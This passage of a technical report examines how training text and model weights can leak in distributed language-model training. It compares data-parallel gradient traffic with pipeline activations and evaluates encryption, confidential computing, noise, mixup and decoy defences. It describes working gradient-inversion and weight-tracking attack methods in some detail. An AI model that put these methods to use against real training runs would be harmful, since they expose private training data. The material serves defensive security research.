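| 0 | 1 | 91.6 | 0.32 | −0.4 | 4.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 92.3 | 0.23 | −2.5 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 69.2 | 1.18 | −2.8 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 4.07 | −2.8 | 4.36 |

Token recovery was low only when the model was badly damaged. An extra loss of 4.07 multiplies perplexity by almost 60. A similar linear map recovered 63% of tokens after layer 6 when nothing was rounded, so the boundary's depth doesn't explain the drop in recovery at layer 3.

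A few extreme values may be the cause. If the rounding used one scale for a whole passage and the largest value was 1,000, eight-bit rounding would use steps of about 8 and turn everything between −4 and 4 into zero. Using separate scales for different values could repair the model, but it would probably also make the text readable again.

The decoder was so simple that its low scores don't show the text was safe. Politis and Pappas's stronger attack also runs candidate tokens through a copy of the front layers. An attacker could round the outputs the same way before comparing them with the recorded activations. The noise would not interfere, since it affected only the gradients.

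The position of the server's first layer was also related to leakage in Qwen3-0.6B. With eight-bit rounding, it explained 91% of the variation in leakage left after accounting for the number of layers trained, compared with 99% in GPT-2. With four-bit rounding and noise, it explained 90% in Qwen3 but only 21% in GPT-2, where the effect was not statistically significant. Knowing the position substantially improved predictions for new runs only with eight-bit rounding. Moving the server's first layer beyond layer 1 also moved the boundary that the attacker observed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

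The number of bits sent per token is a poor guide to either quality or privacy. Rounding GPT-2's activations to four bits ruined its predictions even though it still sent 3,072 bits per token, while ResBM sends 512 and predicts about as well as an uncompressed model. ResBM's layers learned to work with the compression over billions of tokens, whereas GPT-2 had 128 steps to adapt. A compressor that preserves the information later layers use is likely to preserve much of the text as well.

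## How the exposure compares with data-parallel gradient traffic

In data parallelism, the sites exchange weight gradients, which they compute from the same activations and activation gradients that a pipeline would send. Each site adds up the contributions of all its tokens before sending the result, which hides most of the text when the batch is large. However, the summed gradients also give an observer a direct record of how the weights change.

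### One matrix for the whole batch

Take a linear layer with weight matrix W. Write x_t for its input at token t, and δ_t for the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there. The weight gradient is

∂L/∂W = Σ_t δ_t x_tᵀ

Each term is a matrix as large as W, and the site sends only the total.

Suppose a batch has two tokens, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output gradients (1, 2) and (3, 1). The first token contributes a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the second contributes a matrix with rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). The sum of the two matrices has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1).

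Suppose instead that the inputs were (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the output gradients (1, 2) and (2, −1). The first token would contribute rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the second would contribute (0, 2) and (0, −1). These contributions are different, but the total is the same. Infinitely many other pairs of tokens would also fit, so the total alone doesn't determine the data.

A pipeline keeps the tokens separate, but a single boundary doesn't supply both factors of the gradient for the same weight matrix. After normalisation, the activation that crosses the boundary becomes the input x_t to the first matrix of the next stage, but the matching δ_t stays inside that stage. The gradient that comes back is the δ_t of the last matrix before the boundary, whose input stays inside the earlier stage. An observer therefore can't multiply the two recorded vectors to get a weight gradient. With the recovered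 text and a copy of the front layers, they could calculate the missing input and then the weight gradient. Splitting a summed weight gradient back into its per-token terms, as an observer of data-parallel traffic would have to do, is much harder.

| | Pipeline boundary | Data-parallel link |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of examples | Separate vectors for every token, in order | One sum over all tokens since the last exchange |
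| Effect of a larger batch | More vectors, each as readable as before | More tokens mixed into the same sum |
| What the best text attacks need | A close copy of the front layers | The current weights, at least of the first layers, and a small batch |
| Labels | Each gradient contains a clue to its own next token | The output layer's gradient mixes the clues from all positions |
| Information about the weights | Indirect, through the inputs and outputs of stages | Direct, as changes to the weights or the weights themselves |
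| Volume | Grows with the number of tokens | Grows with the size of the model and the number of updates |

### Recovering text from the sum

Attacks on weight gradients work because summing a few terms doesn't completely hide them. Suppose embeddings have three values, with "cat" at (1, 0, 1), "sat" at (0, 1, 1) and "dog" at (1, 1, 0). A batch contains "cat" and "sat", and the output gradients are (1, 2) and (3, 1) as before. The weight gradient now has rows (1, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 3). In both rows, the third value is the sum of the first two. The embeddings of "cat" and "sat" also have this property, but the one for "dog" doesn't, so an attacker can rule out "dog" without separating the two tokens in the batch.

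*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses this check to recover whole batches. If a batch has fewer tokens than the hidden width, and the output gradients are linearly independent, the weight gradient reveals the exact subspace the inputs span. A wrong token's embedding will almost never lie in that subspace. The attack first tests every token in the vocabulary against the gradient of the first attention layer. It then builds sequences one token at a time, as SipIt does, testing each partial sequence against the gradient of the second attention layer. SipIt compares each guess with one recorded vector, whereas DAGER has only a subspace shared by the whole batch. Once the batch has as many tokens as the hidden width, that subspace normally fills the whole space, so every guess passes.

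The attacker usually needs the weights too. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the standard adversary as one who intercepts the messages and knows the full architecture and parameters. This is realistic for a participant in data-parallel training, who has a complete copy of the current model, but less realistic for an eavesdropper on a private model being trained from scratch.

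Three attacks published in 2026 extended these results. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates candidate texts, computes the gradient of each, and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's pass-or-fail check with a gradual search for embeddings close to the subspace. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) recovers some sentences, subtracts their gradients and searches the remainder. The table gives results without added noise. ROUGE scores run from 0 to 100.

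| Attack | Model | Text in one gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | GPT-2 | 32 film-review sentences | ROUGE-1 of 99.6 |
| DAGER | GPT-2 | 64 film-review sentences | ROUGE-1 of 2.3 |
| DAGER | LLaMA-2 7B | 128 film-review sentences | ROUGE-1 of 99.7 |
| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens | Overlap score of 76.4 (DAGER: 31.6) |
| TIGER | Gemma-3-4B | 8 passages of 16 tokens | ROUGE-1 of 92.2 |
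| Shrikanth and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens | 78% of sentences exactly right |

The LLaMA-2 test used a classification loss, while the GPT-2 tests used next-token prediction. Li and Li call their overlap score ROUGE-L in one place and ROUGE-2 in another, though the figures their tables share are identical.

GPT-2's hidden width is 768, and 64 of these sentences probably contain more tokens than that. LLaMA-2 7B's width is 4,096, so a bigger batch can leak from it. Larger models therefore offer less protection at a given batch size.

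Numerical precision matters more here than for activations. When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in bf16, their attack's ROUGE-1 score for batches of four fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, but DAGER's fell to zero. *DAGER* itself reports scores above 99 for Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, so the outcome seems to depend on how the attacker sets the thresholds or where the rounding happens.

LoRA fine-tuning reduces the traffic to the gradients of a few small matrices, but those gradients can still reveal text. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered 98 to 100% of tokens from batches of eight sequences and 42 to 52% from batches of 64.

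None of these studies attacked weight gradients and pipeline traffic from the same model. The closest comparison is between separate experiments on GPT-2 in which the attacker knew the exact weights. SipIt recovered 20-token prompts perfectly, and the rest of the batch wouldn't affect that result because SipIt works on one sequence at a time. DAGER did almost as well on batches of 32 sentences but failed on batches of 64.

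### Separating the sum token by token

Shrikanth and colleagues' attack goes furthest beyond DAGER's limit, and one of its steps partly reconstructs what a pipeline boundary would have sent. They study federated learning, in which several data owners fine-tune a shared model and a server averages their gradients. The attacker is one of the data owners. Each round, it receives the new weights θ_{t+1} and already has the old ones, θ_t, so it can calculate the average gradient:

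G_t = (θ_t − θ_{t+1}) / η

It then subtracts its own contribution and proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the tokens that the others used. If the model has separate input and output tables, only tokens that appeared as inputs have non-zero rows in the gradient of the input table.
2. It separates the gradient of the first feed-forward layer into one vector per distinct token. This vector is the sum of the activation gradients at the output of the first transformer layer, over every place where the token occurred.
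3. It builds candidate sentences from the listed tokens, using the gradient of the output layer and the model's own predictions to choose each next token.
4. It computes the gradients of each candidate and keeps those that match the observed gradient at a consistent scale for several of their tokens.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and repeats the process on what is left.

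In the test on Pythia-160M, the first round found 51 of the 128 sentences and later rounds found another 49. Every accepted sentence was correct.

The second step produces backward signals, but it adds together those for all occurrences of the same token. A pipeline boundary after the first layer would carry a separate gradient for each occurrence, so an observer there would see more than the attacker can reconstruct. The step also fails when the batch has more distinct tokens than the feed-forward layer has hidden values.

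The third step relies on labels, which the output layer's gradient contains in mixed form. If u_v is the output vector for token v and h is the last hidden state at some position, that position contributes

∂L/∂u_v = (p_v − 1) h if v is the true next token, and p_v h otherwise

The gradient for v therefore combines the hidden states of all the contexts that v followed, minus a background contribution from every other position. An attacker can test whether v follows a partial sentence by computing the partial sentence's hidden state and checking whether it points in the direction the gradient implies. The attack recovered nothing without this check.

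Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from sums of up to four times as many tokens as the hidden width. DAGER and SOMP recovered no exact sentences in the same tests. That comparison understates how much DAGER recovered. DAGER can't recover a sequence's last token because the model never uses it as an input, so a sentence missing only that token still counted as a failure.

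The full attack also needs a model in which attention and the feed-forward step take the same input, as in Pythia and GPT-J. In most other models the feed-forward step comes after attention, so even in the first layer its input depends on earlier tokens, and the attack's second step doesn't work. A reduced version of the attack recovered 7 of 32 short sentences from Mistral-7B, which has the more common design.

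### What a large batch hides

A useful measure of mixing is the number of tokens in the gradient sum divided by the hidden width. DAGER works up to a ratio of about one, and Shrikanth and colleagues reached four before recovery fell towards zero. In the earlier example based on Llama 3 405B, each of two sites would sum gradients over 8.4 million tokens before every exchange, a ratio of 512. If 128 copies of the model shared the batch, even a single copy's gradient would have a ratio of eight.

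Current attacks would need to improve more than a hundredfold to recover text from the traffic between the two sites. The limit has risen from one to four in two and a half years and could rise again, but a gap this large gives real protection. A pipeline carrying the same batch lacks this protection because its ratio is always one token per vector.

Small fine-tuning runs are closer to the limit. A batch of 32 sequences of 100 tokens has 3,200 tokens, fewer than LLaMA-2 7B's hidden width of 4,096. With 2,000 tokens per sequence, the token count would be almost 16 times the hidden width.

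Large batches also hide rare words less well than common ones. If a token occurs only once in a batch, its row in the gradient of the input embedding table comes from that single position, however many other tokens the batch contains. The row shows that the token was present, and its values depend on the words that followed. An attacker who knew the weights might use it to infer what a document said after an unusual name. But a single row contains much less information than the activations of a whole passage, and most names consist of several common tokens.

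### Several steps between exchanges

A method such as DiLoCo adds together many steps as well as many tokens. With plain gradient descent, the total change in a site's weights after k steps is

θ_0 − θ_k = η Σ_τ ∇L_τ(θ_τ), for τ = 0 to k − 1

where L_τ is the loss on the batch at step τ. The observer sees the weights at the start and end but not the ones in between, so it can't calculate exactly what gradient a guessed text would have produced.

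*A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows that treating the total weight change over several local steps as a single gradient gets less accurate as the number of steps grows. Some attacks, including one in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026), instead look for one set of weights between the start and the end where the gradient points in nearly the same direction as the total change. Ghosh and Bhattacharya average the gradient at seven points along a curve between the starting and final weights. On small colour photographs, their reconstructions scored 0.87 for structural similarity after 100 local steps and 0.78 after 250, compared with 0.38 and 0.22 for an attack designed for a single gradient.

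The 250 steps were 50 passes over the same few images, so the total contained only those images. These results therefore don't mean that long gaps between exchanges leave the data exposed. The evidence on text has the same limitation. DAGER scored 96.0 against GPT-2 after 20 passes over 16 sentences, and Li and Li scored 95.7 in a similar test.

Most of the protection comes from new data rather than from the number of steps. A large training run uses new text at almost every step, so in the Llama 3 405B example, 500 steps between exchanges would put about 4.2 billion tokens from each site into one update, a ratio of 256,000.

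The optimiser can also make the attack harder. Shrikanth and colleagues found that the attack recovered nothing when the server applied Adam to the average gradient. Adam's first update depends mostly on the sign of each value, so most of the information about size is lost. They warn that an attack designed for Adam might still work. Someone reading the link in ordinary data parallelism would not face this problem, because the sites exchange gradients before the optimiser uses them. In DiLoCo, each site applies its own optimiser before the exchange.

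### Following the weights

Data parallelism is worse than a pipeline at keeping the model itself secret. Anyone who has the starting weights and sees every update can calculate the current ones:

θ_T = θ_0 − (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_T)

where u_t is the change at step t. In fine-tuning, θ_0 is often public. If the sites exchange gradients rather than finished updates, the observer must also know the optimiser's settings and repeat its calculations, but doesn't need any of the text. Nor does the observer have to store the traffic. They can apply each update as it arrives and keep only the latest model and the optimiser's running totals.

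Reconstructing a model from recorded data-parallel traffic is much easier than imitating its pipeline stages, and the sites have complete copies from the start. An eavesdropper's main obstacles are encryption, the lack of a starting copy and gaps in the recording. If the sites exchange finished updates, missing one leaves an error equal to that update in the eavesdropper's copy. If they exchange gradients, a gap also makes the eavesdropper's estimate of the optimiser's running totals inaccurate for a while.

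An observer's starting copy of the weights may matter less over a long run. Many developers use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. If an observer began with the wrong weights but applied the same gradients, the initial error would shrink by the same factor. With a step size of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1, each step reduces the error by 0.001%. After 100,000 steps about 37% would remain, and after 400,000 steps about 2%. This calculation assumes a complete and accurate record of the gradients, and it doesn't show how small the error must be before the copied model works.

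Some systems send the weights themselves. Data parallelism often uses ZeRO, a memory-saving method in which each machine updates only part of the model. The machines then collect the updated parts from one another, as Chen and colleagues describe. If the machines are at different sites, the new weights cross the link at every step, so an observer doesn't need a starting copy of the model.

### Runs that combine both splits

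In a run that uses both pipeline and data parallelism, the exposure depends on which traffic travels between sites. If the pipeline is split across two data centres and each centre holds all the copies of its own stages, only activations and activation gradients cross the link. If each centre holds a complete pipeline, only weight gradients or updates cross it. A developer who mainly wants to protect the training text has reason to prefer a complete pipeline at each centre if the batches are large, while one who mainly wants to protect the weights has reason to prefer splitting the pipeline.

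In volunteer runs such as Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B, an attacker could combine both kinds of traffic. During a run from scratch, an outsider lacks the current weights, but traffic between copies of the first stage can supply them. In Orion-100B, someone who could read that traffic and the activations leaving the first stage would have a copy of the stage's weights that was rarely more than about 10 steps old. In Pluralis-8B, each exchange covered only a twentieth of a stage's weights, so collecting a full set would take at least 400 steps, and the oldest parts would be out of date by then.

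An attacker may also be able to recover text directly from the traffic between copies of the first stage, since DAGER uses only the gradients of the first two attention layers. But the limit on batch size would still apply. In most large runs, the attacker would learn more by using that traffic to obtain the weights and then reading the activations.

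## Protecting the signals, the link and the sites

Encryption can stop an eavesdropper from reading the traffic between sites, and it adds little overhead. It does not protect against whoever runs the next stage, because that stage needs readable activations to do its work. To protect against a compromised stage, a developer has to hide the computation from the machine's operator, keep the most revealing layers at a trusted site, or change the signals so that they are harder to invert.

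### Encrypting the link

Training clusters often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data directly from one machine's memory to another's. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out that RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication. One common version, RoCE v2, sends the data in ordinary internet packets, and Avesani and colleagues note that standard tools can inspect them. Unless the developer adds encryption, anyone who taps the link can read the activations and gradients.

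A developer can add it at several points:

- MACsec encrypts each Ethernet frame at one end of a link and decrypts it at the other.
- IPsec encrypts internet packets, which stay encrypted as they pass through the routers on their way.
- Some network cards encrypt RDMA traffic themselves, so nothing between the two machines can read it.

MACsec uses AES-GCM, a cipher that encrypts the data and attaches a tag calculated with the secret key. If someone without the key alters a message or forges gradients, the tag doesn't match and the receiver discards the message.

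MACsec is fast because it runs in hardware. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of Ethernet To 800G And MACsec Encryption*, chips in network cards and switches can encrypt links at full speed, up to 800 gigabits per second. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to each frame, less than 1% of a packet with 4,096 bytes of data.

Software encryption is slower, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the limit for one processor core at about 13.9 gigabytes per second. At that speed, encrypting 3.2 terabits per second, the capacity of the links in the GeoPipe test, would occupy about 29 cores in each direction. One core is enough for a volunteer run, because it can encrypt data about a thousand times as fast as a 100-megabit home connection can send it.

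The other two options have drawbacks at high speed. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* considers IPsec too slow for RDMA and warns that network cards with built-in encryption are expensive and tie the buyer to one manufacturer. Its design moves the encryption into a programmable switch.

According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), MACsec secures the connections between regional hubs in a network that joins tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) in several data centres. Those connections can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between two regions, and the lower figure equals 20,000 ports of 800 gigabits per second each. The post doesn't explain how Meta divides its models between sites, so it isn't evidence that activations cross these links.

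MACsec originally protected local networks, but Cisco's *Configure WAN MACsec on Catalyst 8500* describes a version for long-distance links that pass through another company's network. It still protects data only between two MACsec devices. The switches at either end handle readable data, which an intruder in one of them could copy. For this reason, Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that large AI clusters need more than one kind of encryption. None of these kinds of encryption hides the length and timing of messages.

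### Hiding the computation from the site that runs it

Any stage that can decrypt its inputs can also leak them. Politis and Pappas (2026) give an example from their own research programme in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*. A client multiplied its activations by a secret rotation matrix Q, much like the transforms that make stolen stages incompatible, and the server reversed the rotation before running its layers. An eavesdropper without Q recovered only 3.71% of the tokens. But the server held Q in memory, so anyone who broke into it would get the original activations.

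Homomorphic encryption would in principle let a stage compute on data it can't read. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Mixology*, judge it impractical for large language models because transformers contain many nonlinear steps, which are slow and difficult to carry out on encrypted numbers. Politis and Pappas compared published figures and put the overhead of cryptographic methods at 100 to 10,000 times normal computation. At 100 times, the 40-day Pluralis-8B run would have taken about 11 years.

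Confidential computing has far less overhead. It runs the program in a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware encrypts that area's memory with keys the machine's operator never has, and it detects tampering. It also signs a record of the software it loaded, so a data owner can check what is running before sending anything, which is called attestation.

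Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured how much the protection slows jobs on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs by running the same jobs with it on and off. When it was on, the system encrypted the data and commands passing between the main processor and the GPUs, as well as the traffic between the GPUs. Training in bf16 became 10 to 13% slower, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between GPUs.

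Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only how its security features affected performance. They tested only one machine, whereas a pipeline has to send activations between machines. They describe such transfers as harder under confidential computing but didn't time them. Data moved between the main processor and each GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second, because a single core handled the encryption for each GPU. If the 0.55 terabytes in the Llama 3 405B example had to leave this way, the transfer would take about 55 seconds through one GPU and 7 seconds through eight. A site with thousands of GPUs could spread the transfer across enough of them to make the delay negligible.

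The arrangement suits a company that rents machines and supplies the program itself. It helps much less if the remote party chooses the program, because attestation shows only which software is running. Software that saves every activation would pass the check if nobody had examined it. Volunteers usually can't offer the arrangement because consumer graphics cards generally lack the feature. The machine's operator can still measure power use and watch the network traffic. That could matter for mixture-of-experts models if, as Nuriyev and Kulp suggest, knowing which GPU is active is enough to reveal text.

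### Keeping both ends of the model at home

A developer who trusts only site A can also keep the last layers and the loss there, as in U-shaped split learning, so that site B receives neither tokens nor labels. Liu and colleagues point out that this doubles the traffic, because activations and gradients each cross the link twice. In the Llama 3 405B example, traffic would rise from 0.55 to 1.1 terabytes per step in each direction.

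Site B could still reconstruct the text. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, assuming that the server has the client's current weights at every step. BiSR, the attack that matches both activations and gradients, achieved ROUGE-1 scores of 0.95 to 1.00 on all three private datasets.

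Even without searching, a server could recover much of the text in counselling conversations. It only had to feed the output of its own layers into a copy of the client's last layers and read off the predicted tokens. This scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the conversations, but no more than 0.13 on short customer requests. The conversation scores rose during training because fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the same private text the server is trying to recover.

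Moving the first cut deeper into the model gives the attacker more layers to invert, but site A has to do more of the computation. In Politis and Pappas's GPT-2 experiment, doubling the client's layers from three to six barely hindered the attacker who used gradients.

Cutting the model at a deeper layer helps more against an attacker who starts with little information. Politis and Pappas report a test on a 27-billion-parameter model with secretly rotated activations, in which the attacker used known tokens to work out the rotation. To recover half of the tokens, the attacker needed about 258 known tokens at layer 1, 356 at layer 4 and 618 at layer 8, though 618 tokens is only about a page of text.

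Placement probably protects more in a run from scratch, where site B has no public version of the front layers. Keeping more layers at site A also leaves fewer weights for an intruder at site B to steal.

### Why the sites can't just exchange sums

Secure aggregation is a standard way to protect the updates that data owners exchange in federated learning. Suppose two owners want to add 5 and 3 without revealing either number. They agree on a random mask, say 7. The first sends 5 + 7 = 12 and the second sends 3 − 7 = −4. The server adds these to get the right total, 8, but can't tell what either owner started with. The method works because data parallelism needs only the total.

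A pipeline stage needs each activation separately. The masks would cancel only if the stage added activations from different passages together, and the result would be useless. A nonlinear layer's output for a sum can differ from the sum of its outputs for the parts. For example, a layer that replaces negative values with zero turns 2 and −1 into 2 and 0, which add up to 2, but it turns their sum, 1, into 1. The stage also couldn't use the sum to produce a separate prediction for each token.

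Jin and colleagues accordingly treat secure aggregation as a defence for model updates and consider the traffic at the cut separately. In a run that combines both splits, secure aggregation could hide what each copy of a stage contributes when the copies average their gradients, but the activations sent to the next stage would be as exposed as before.

### Adding noise

Clipping and noise are the simplest changes to the signals. The sender shortens any activation that is longer than a limit C, then adds a random number to each of its values. With enough noise, this gives differential privacy, a formal limit on what an observer can learn. A randomised method M provides it if, for any two activations x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

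P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

If δ is very small, seeing the output can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most about e^ε, so a small ε means strong privacy.

A small ε requires noise much larger than the activation itself. In September 2026, Politis and Pappas examined a split-training system that compressed each activation to 64 values, clipped it to a length of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 to each value. The noise typically had a length of 0.35 × √64 = 2.8, nearly three times the maximum activation length. By a standard conversion with δ = 0.00001, ε is still about 44 for a single token. The factor e^44 is around 10¹⁹, more than enough to single out one token from any vocabulary. Reducing ε to 1 would take noise nearly 80 times as long as the activation.

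Politis and Pappas call the system's formal guarantee vacuous, but the attacks they tried on its activations did hardly better than guessing. Because ε is large, these failed attacks are the only evidence that the text is unreadable, though a large ε doesn't prove that it can be read. The protection depended on combining several measures. Early versions that only rotated the activations leaked 18 to 66% of tokens, and noise alone ruined the model before it was strong enough to hide the signal.

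Jin and colleagues compared several protections during fine-tuning in which the client held both ends of the model. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks, classifying customer requests and writing replies in counselling conversations. Text recovery is the highest ROUGE-1 score from any of four attacks.

| Protection | Requests: text recovered | Requests: accuracy | Counselling: text recovered | Counselling: reply score |
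|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 83.6% | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Noise on token embeddings | 0.97 | 63.4% | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Noise on activations | 0.99 | 60.2% | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| NoPeek | 0.86 | 0.0% | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| PrivPair | 0.04 | 79.1% | 0.27 | 0.39 |

With noise on the activations, fine-tuning on the customer requests gave no benefit over the original model, which had scored 61.2%. The noise also failed to hide the text. Three of the four attacks used the gradients, which neither noise method changed.

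Jin and colleagues give a deeper reason why noise is a poor defense for language models. In a language model, the part that predicts the next token also serves as the attacker's decoder, so noise that prevents it from revealing the text also prevents it from learning. In an image classifier, the attacker's decoder is separate from the model being trained, so noise might disrupt the decoder without disrupting the model.

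### Training the signals to reveal less

NoPeek changes the training objective instead of adding noise. It penalises the model when activations depend statistically on the input, measured by distance correlation:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · dCor(input embeddings, activations)

A larger λ puts more weight on privacy, but in Jin and colleagues' test, the penalty made the model useless before it hid the text. A next-token predictor has to depend on its input, so a strong penalty works against the task.

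PrivPair, Jin and colleagues' own method, uses two small networks that stay on the client. The first distorts the activations before they go to the server, and the second corrects the server's output before it enters the last layers. The server's layers stay frozen. The method slowed the main training loop by 5 to 7% and increased the total time, including preparation, by about 40%.

The low recovery scores in the table may overstate its protection. BiSR begins with a decoder, which Jin and colleagues trained on undistorted activations because they reasoned that an attacker couldn't obtain distorted activations for known text. But the client prepares the two networks by running public text through the whole model, both with and without the distortion. Unless the client has its own copy of the middle layers, the server receives both versions of each activation and could learn to convert one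 into the other.

Gu and colleagues limit the information in each activation with a method called ADMI. A small network turns every value into an average μ and a spread σ, and the client sends a random draw from that distribution. During training, each value adds a penalty of

½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero when the value is pure noise, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. It is 2 when μ = 2 and σ = 1, and about 3.8 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. Because the penalty is higher for large or precise values, the network learns to send only what the task needs. Another small network keeps an undistorted version at the client to help repair the server's output. ADMI also makes the client's last layers differ from their public version, so that an attacker can't simply use the public layers to read the server's output.

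On financial questions, ADMI cut the attack score for Llama3-8B from 0.883 to 0.014, while answer quality fell only from 0.527 to 0.515. Noise based on differential privacy left the attack score at 0.85. ADMI was less effective for Qwen2.5-7B on general questions, where it reduced the score from 0.985 to 0.27. These attacks targeted finished models in use, when no gradients cross the link, so the results don't show whether ADMI protects the text during training.

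Both PrivPair and ADMI require the same party to hold the first and last layers, so neither would work unchanged in a pipeline that passes activations through a chain of independent parties. PrivPair also relies on middle layers that are already trained, so it can't protect a training run that starts from scratch.

### Mixing in decoys

Secret mixup blends each activation x with a decoy c, which is a real activation from earlier in the run:

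m = 0.75x + 0.25c

If x is (2, 0) and c is (0, 4), the client sends (1.5, 1). The gradient g that comes back belongs to the mixture, so the client runs the decoy separately to get its gradient, g_c, and corrects the result:

g_x = (g − 0.25g_c) / 0.75

This would be exact if the server's layers were linear. They aren't, so the front layers learn from slightly wrong gradients.

Politis and Pappas tested secret mixup on GPT-2 in October 2026. The attacker rebuilt at most 1.48% of the 32-token documents exactly, but recovered 83 to 91% of the tokens. Perplexity was 32% higher with the boundary after layer 3 and 27% higher after layer 6.

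The document score is low partly because a single wrong token makes the whole document count as wrong. If 90% of tokens were right and errors were independent, only about 3% of these documents would be perfect.

Mixup also protected names better than numbers. The attacker recovered 48 to 66% of names, compared with 67 to 97% without mixup, but still recovered 94 to 97% of numbers. A company protecting account balances or medical measurements would gain very little. These are minimum figures, because Politis and Pappas reused their attacks on the unprotected model without adapting them to the mixing.

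MixGuard, which Chen and colleagues proposed in June 2026, mixes more thoroughly. The client inserts secret tokens into the text, uses secret vectors and matrices to combine the text's activations with those of several other passages, and decodes the server's output. It also perturbs the gradients it returns. Chen and colleagues report that the models performed about as well as ones trained without a split, and that MixGuard resisted four attacks better than earlier defences, including when the attacker knew about the method. Like PrivPair, it needs the client to hold both ends of the model.

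A system can also send decoys as separate rows mixed in with the real ones. The system that Politis and Pappas examined in September 2026 sent blocks of 80 rows, 32 real and 48 decoys. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 32 rows out of 80, so the server should not have been able to guess which were real.

The gradients gave the answer away. The client computed the loss on the real rows only and then sent the server the gradient for every row. A row that doesn't affect the loss has a gradient of exactly zero:

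∂L/∂x_j = 0 for every decoy j

The server could therefore pick out the real rows by looking for nonzero rows. This worked on all 4,096 blocks, or frames, in each of nine runs. The system had passed its original privacy test, which checked only the activations.

The leak revealed which rows were real, which is much less than revealing the text. Gradient-based attacks on the contents recovered only 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points more tokens than always guessing the most common one. That version of the system also predicted text badly, with an extra loss of about 0.92 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 2.5. But Politis and Pappas found the same flaw in a version with acceptable quality. In all six runs, that version passed the test when the attacker could use only the activations and failed when the attacker could also use the gradients.

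Clipping each row's gradient and adding noise removed the zeros and stopped the leak. None of the 1,024 frames in each test run revealed its real rows. The extra loss was only about 0.01 nats, far below the roughly 0.24 to 0.28 nats that secret mixup added for GPT-2. Noise adds little loss when it only has to hide whether a row is zero, but hiding the words themselves takes much more noise.

### Testing whether a protection works

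The decoy case shows why a test has to include everything the attacker receives. During training, that means both activations and gradients, since the flaw appeared only when someone examined the gradients. Message timing may also leak information, but Politis and Pappas did not test it.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a protection works unless the same attack succeeds on unprotected traffic. In the September study, Politis and Pappas trained a decoder that scored 24 percentage points above guessing on unprotected activations but less than 1 point above guessing on protected ones. This suggests that the protection caused the failure. The same decoder scored close to guessing on unprotected activations from another version of the system, so failing on a protected copy of that version would not have shown that the protection worked.

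Politis and Pappas's November 2026 paper reviews more cases from their own programme. In one project, a programming error matched each activation with the wrong token. For the text "the cat sat", the test compared the activation for "the" with "cat", and the one for "cat" with "sat". It therefore measured how well the activations predicted the next word, although the researchers thought it measured how well an attacker could recover the current one. The results did not show how private the input was.

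Another project tried 19 designs and required 24 attack tests, but only four of the tests proved able to detect a known leak. Those four found leaks in 13 designs, and these findings hold even though the other 20 tests can't be relied on to show that a design is safe. The remaining six designs failed because the model got worse or the server's layers didn't help it learn.

The researchers then rebuilt their tests and tried seven new designs based on rounding and noise. All seven leaked far more than the limits allowed about general features of the text, such as how much of it was punctuation. An attacker could learn these features without reconstructing a single sentence. All this evidence comes from one group's review of its own past experiments, so it doesn't show how common these mistakes are elsewhere.

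The choice of score also affects how safe a system appears. Secret mixup looks strong when scored by perfectly recovered documents but weak when scored by recovered tokens. In the October study, Politis and Pappas also tested a method that protects against tampering by running three copies of the server's layers and taking the median of their outputs. It changed token recovery by less than one percentage point, yet document recovery for one attack fell from 43.8% to 36.1%. Document scores alone would have made it look like a privacy protection. Both scores are necessary, and separate figures for names and numbers help because those are often the secrets.

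The 3.71% that an eavesdropper recovered from the rotated activations was an average over three sessions, which ranged from 2.34% to 5.73%. Data in the session with the highest recovery was therefore less protected than the average suggests.

Tests of model quality need the same care. One protected model in the November review had an extra loss of 0.034 nats, within the limit its developers had set, but the share of answer tokens it predicted correctly fell from 34.8% to 18.2%. In the same project, small models that the client trained alone, without sending anything, outperformed the split model in all six comparisons.

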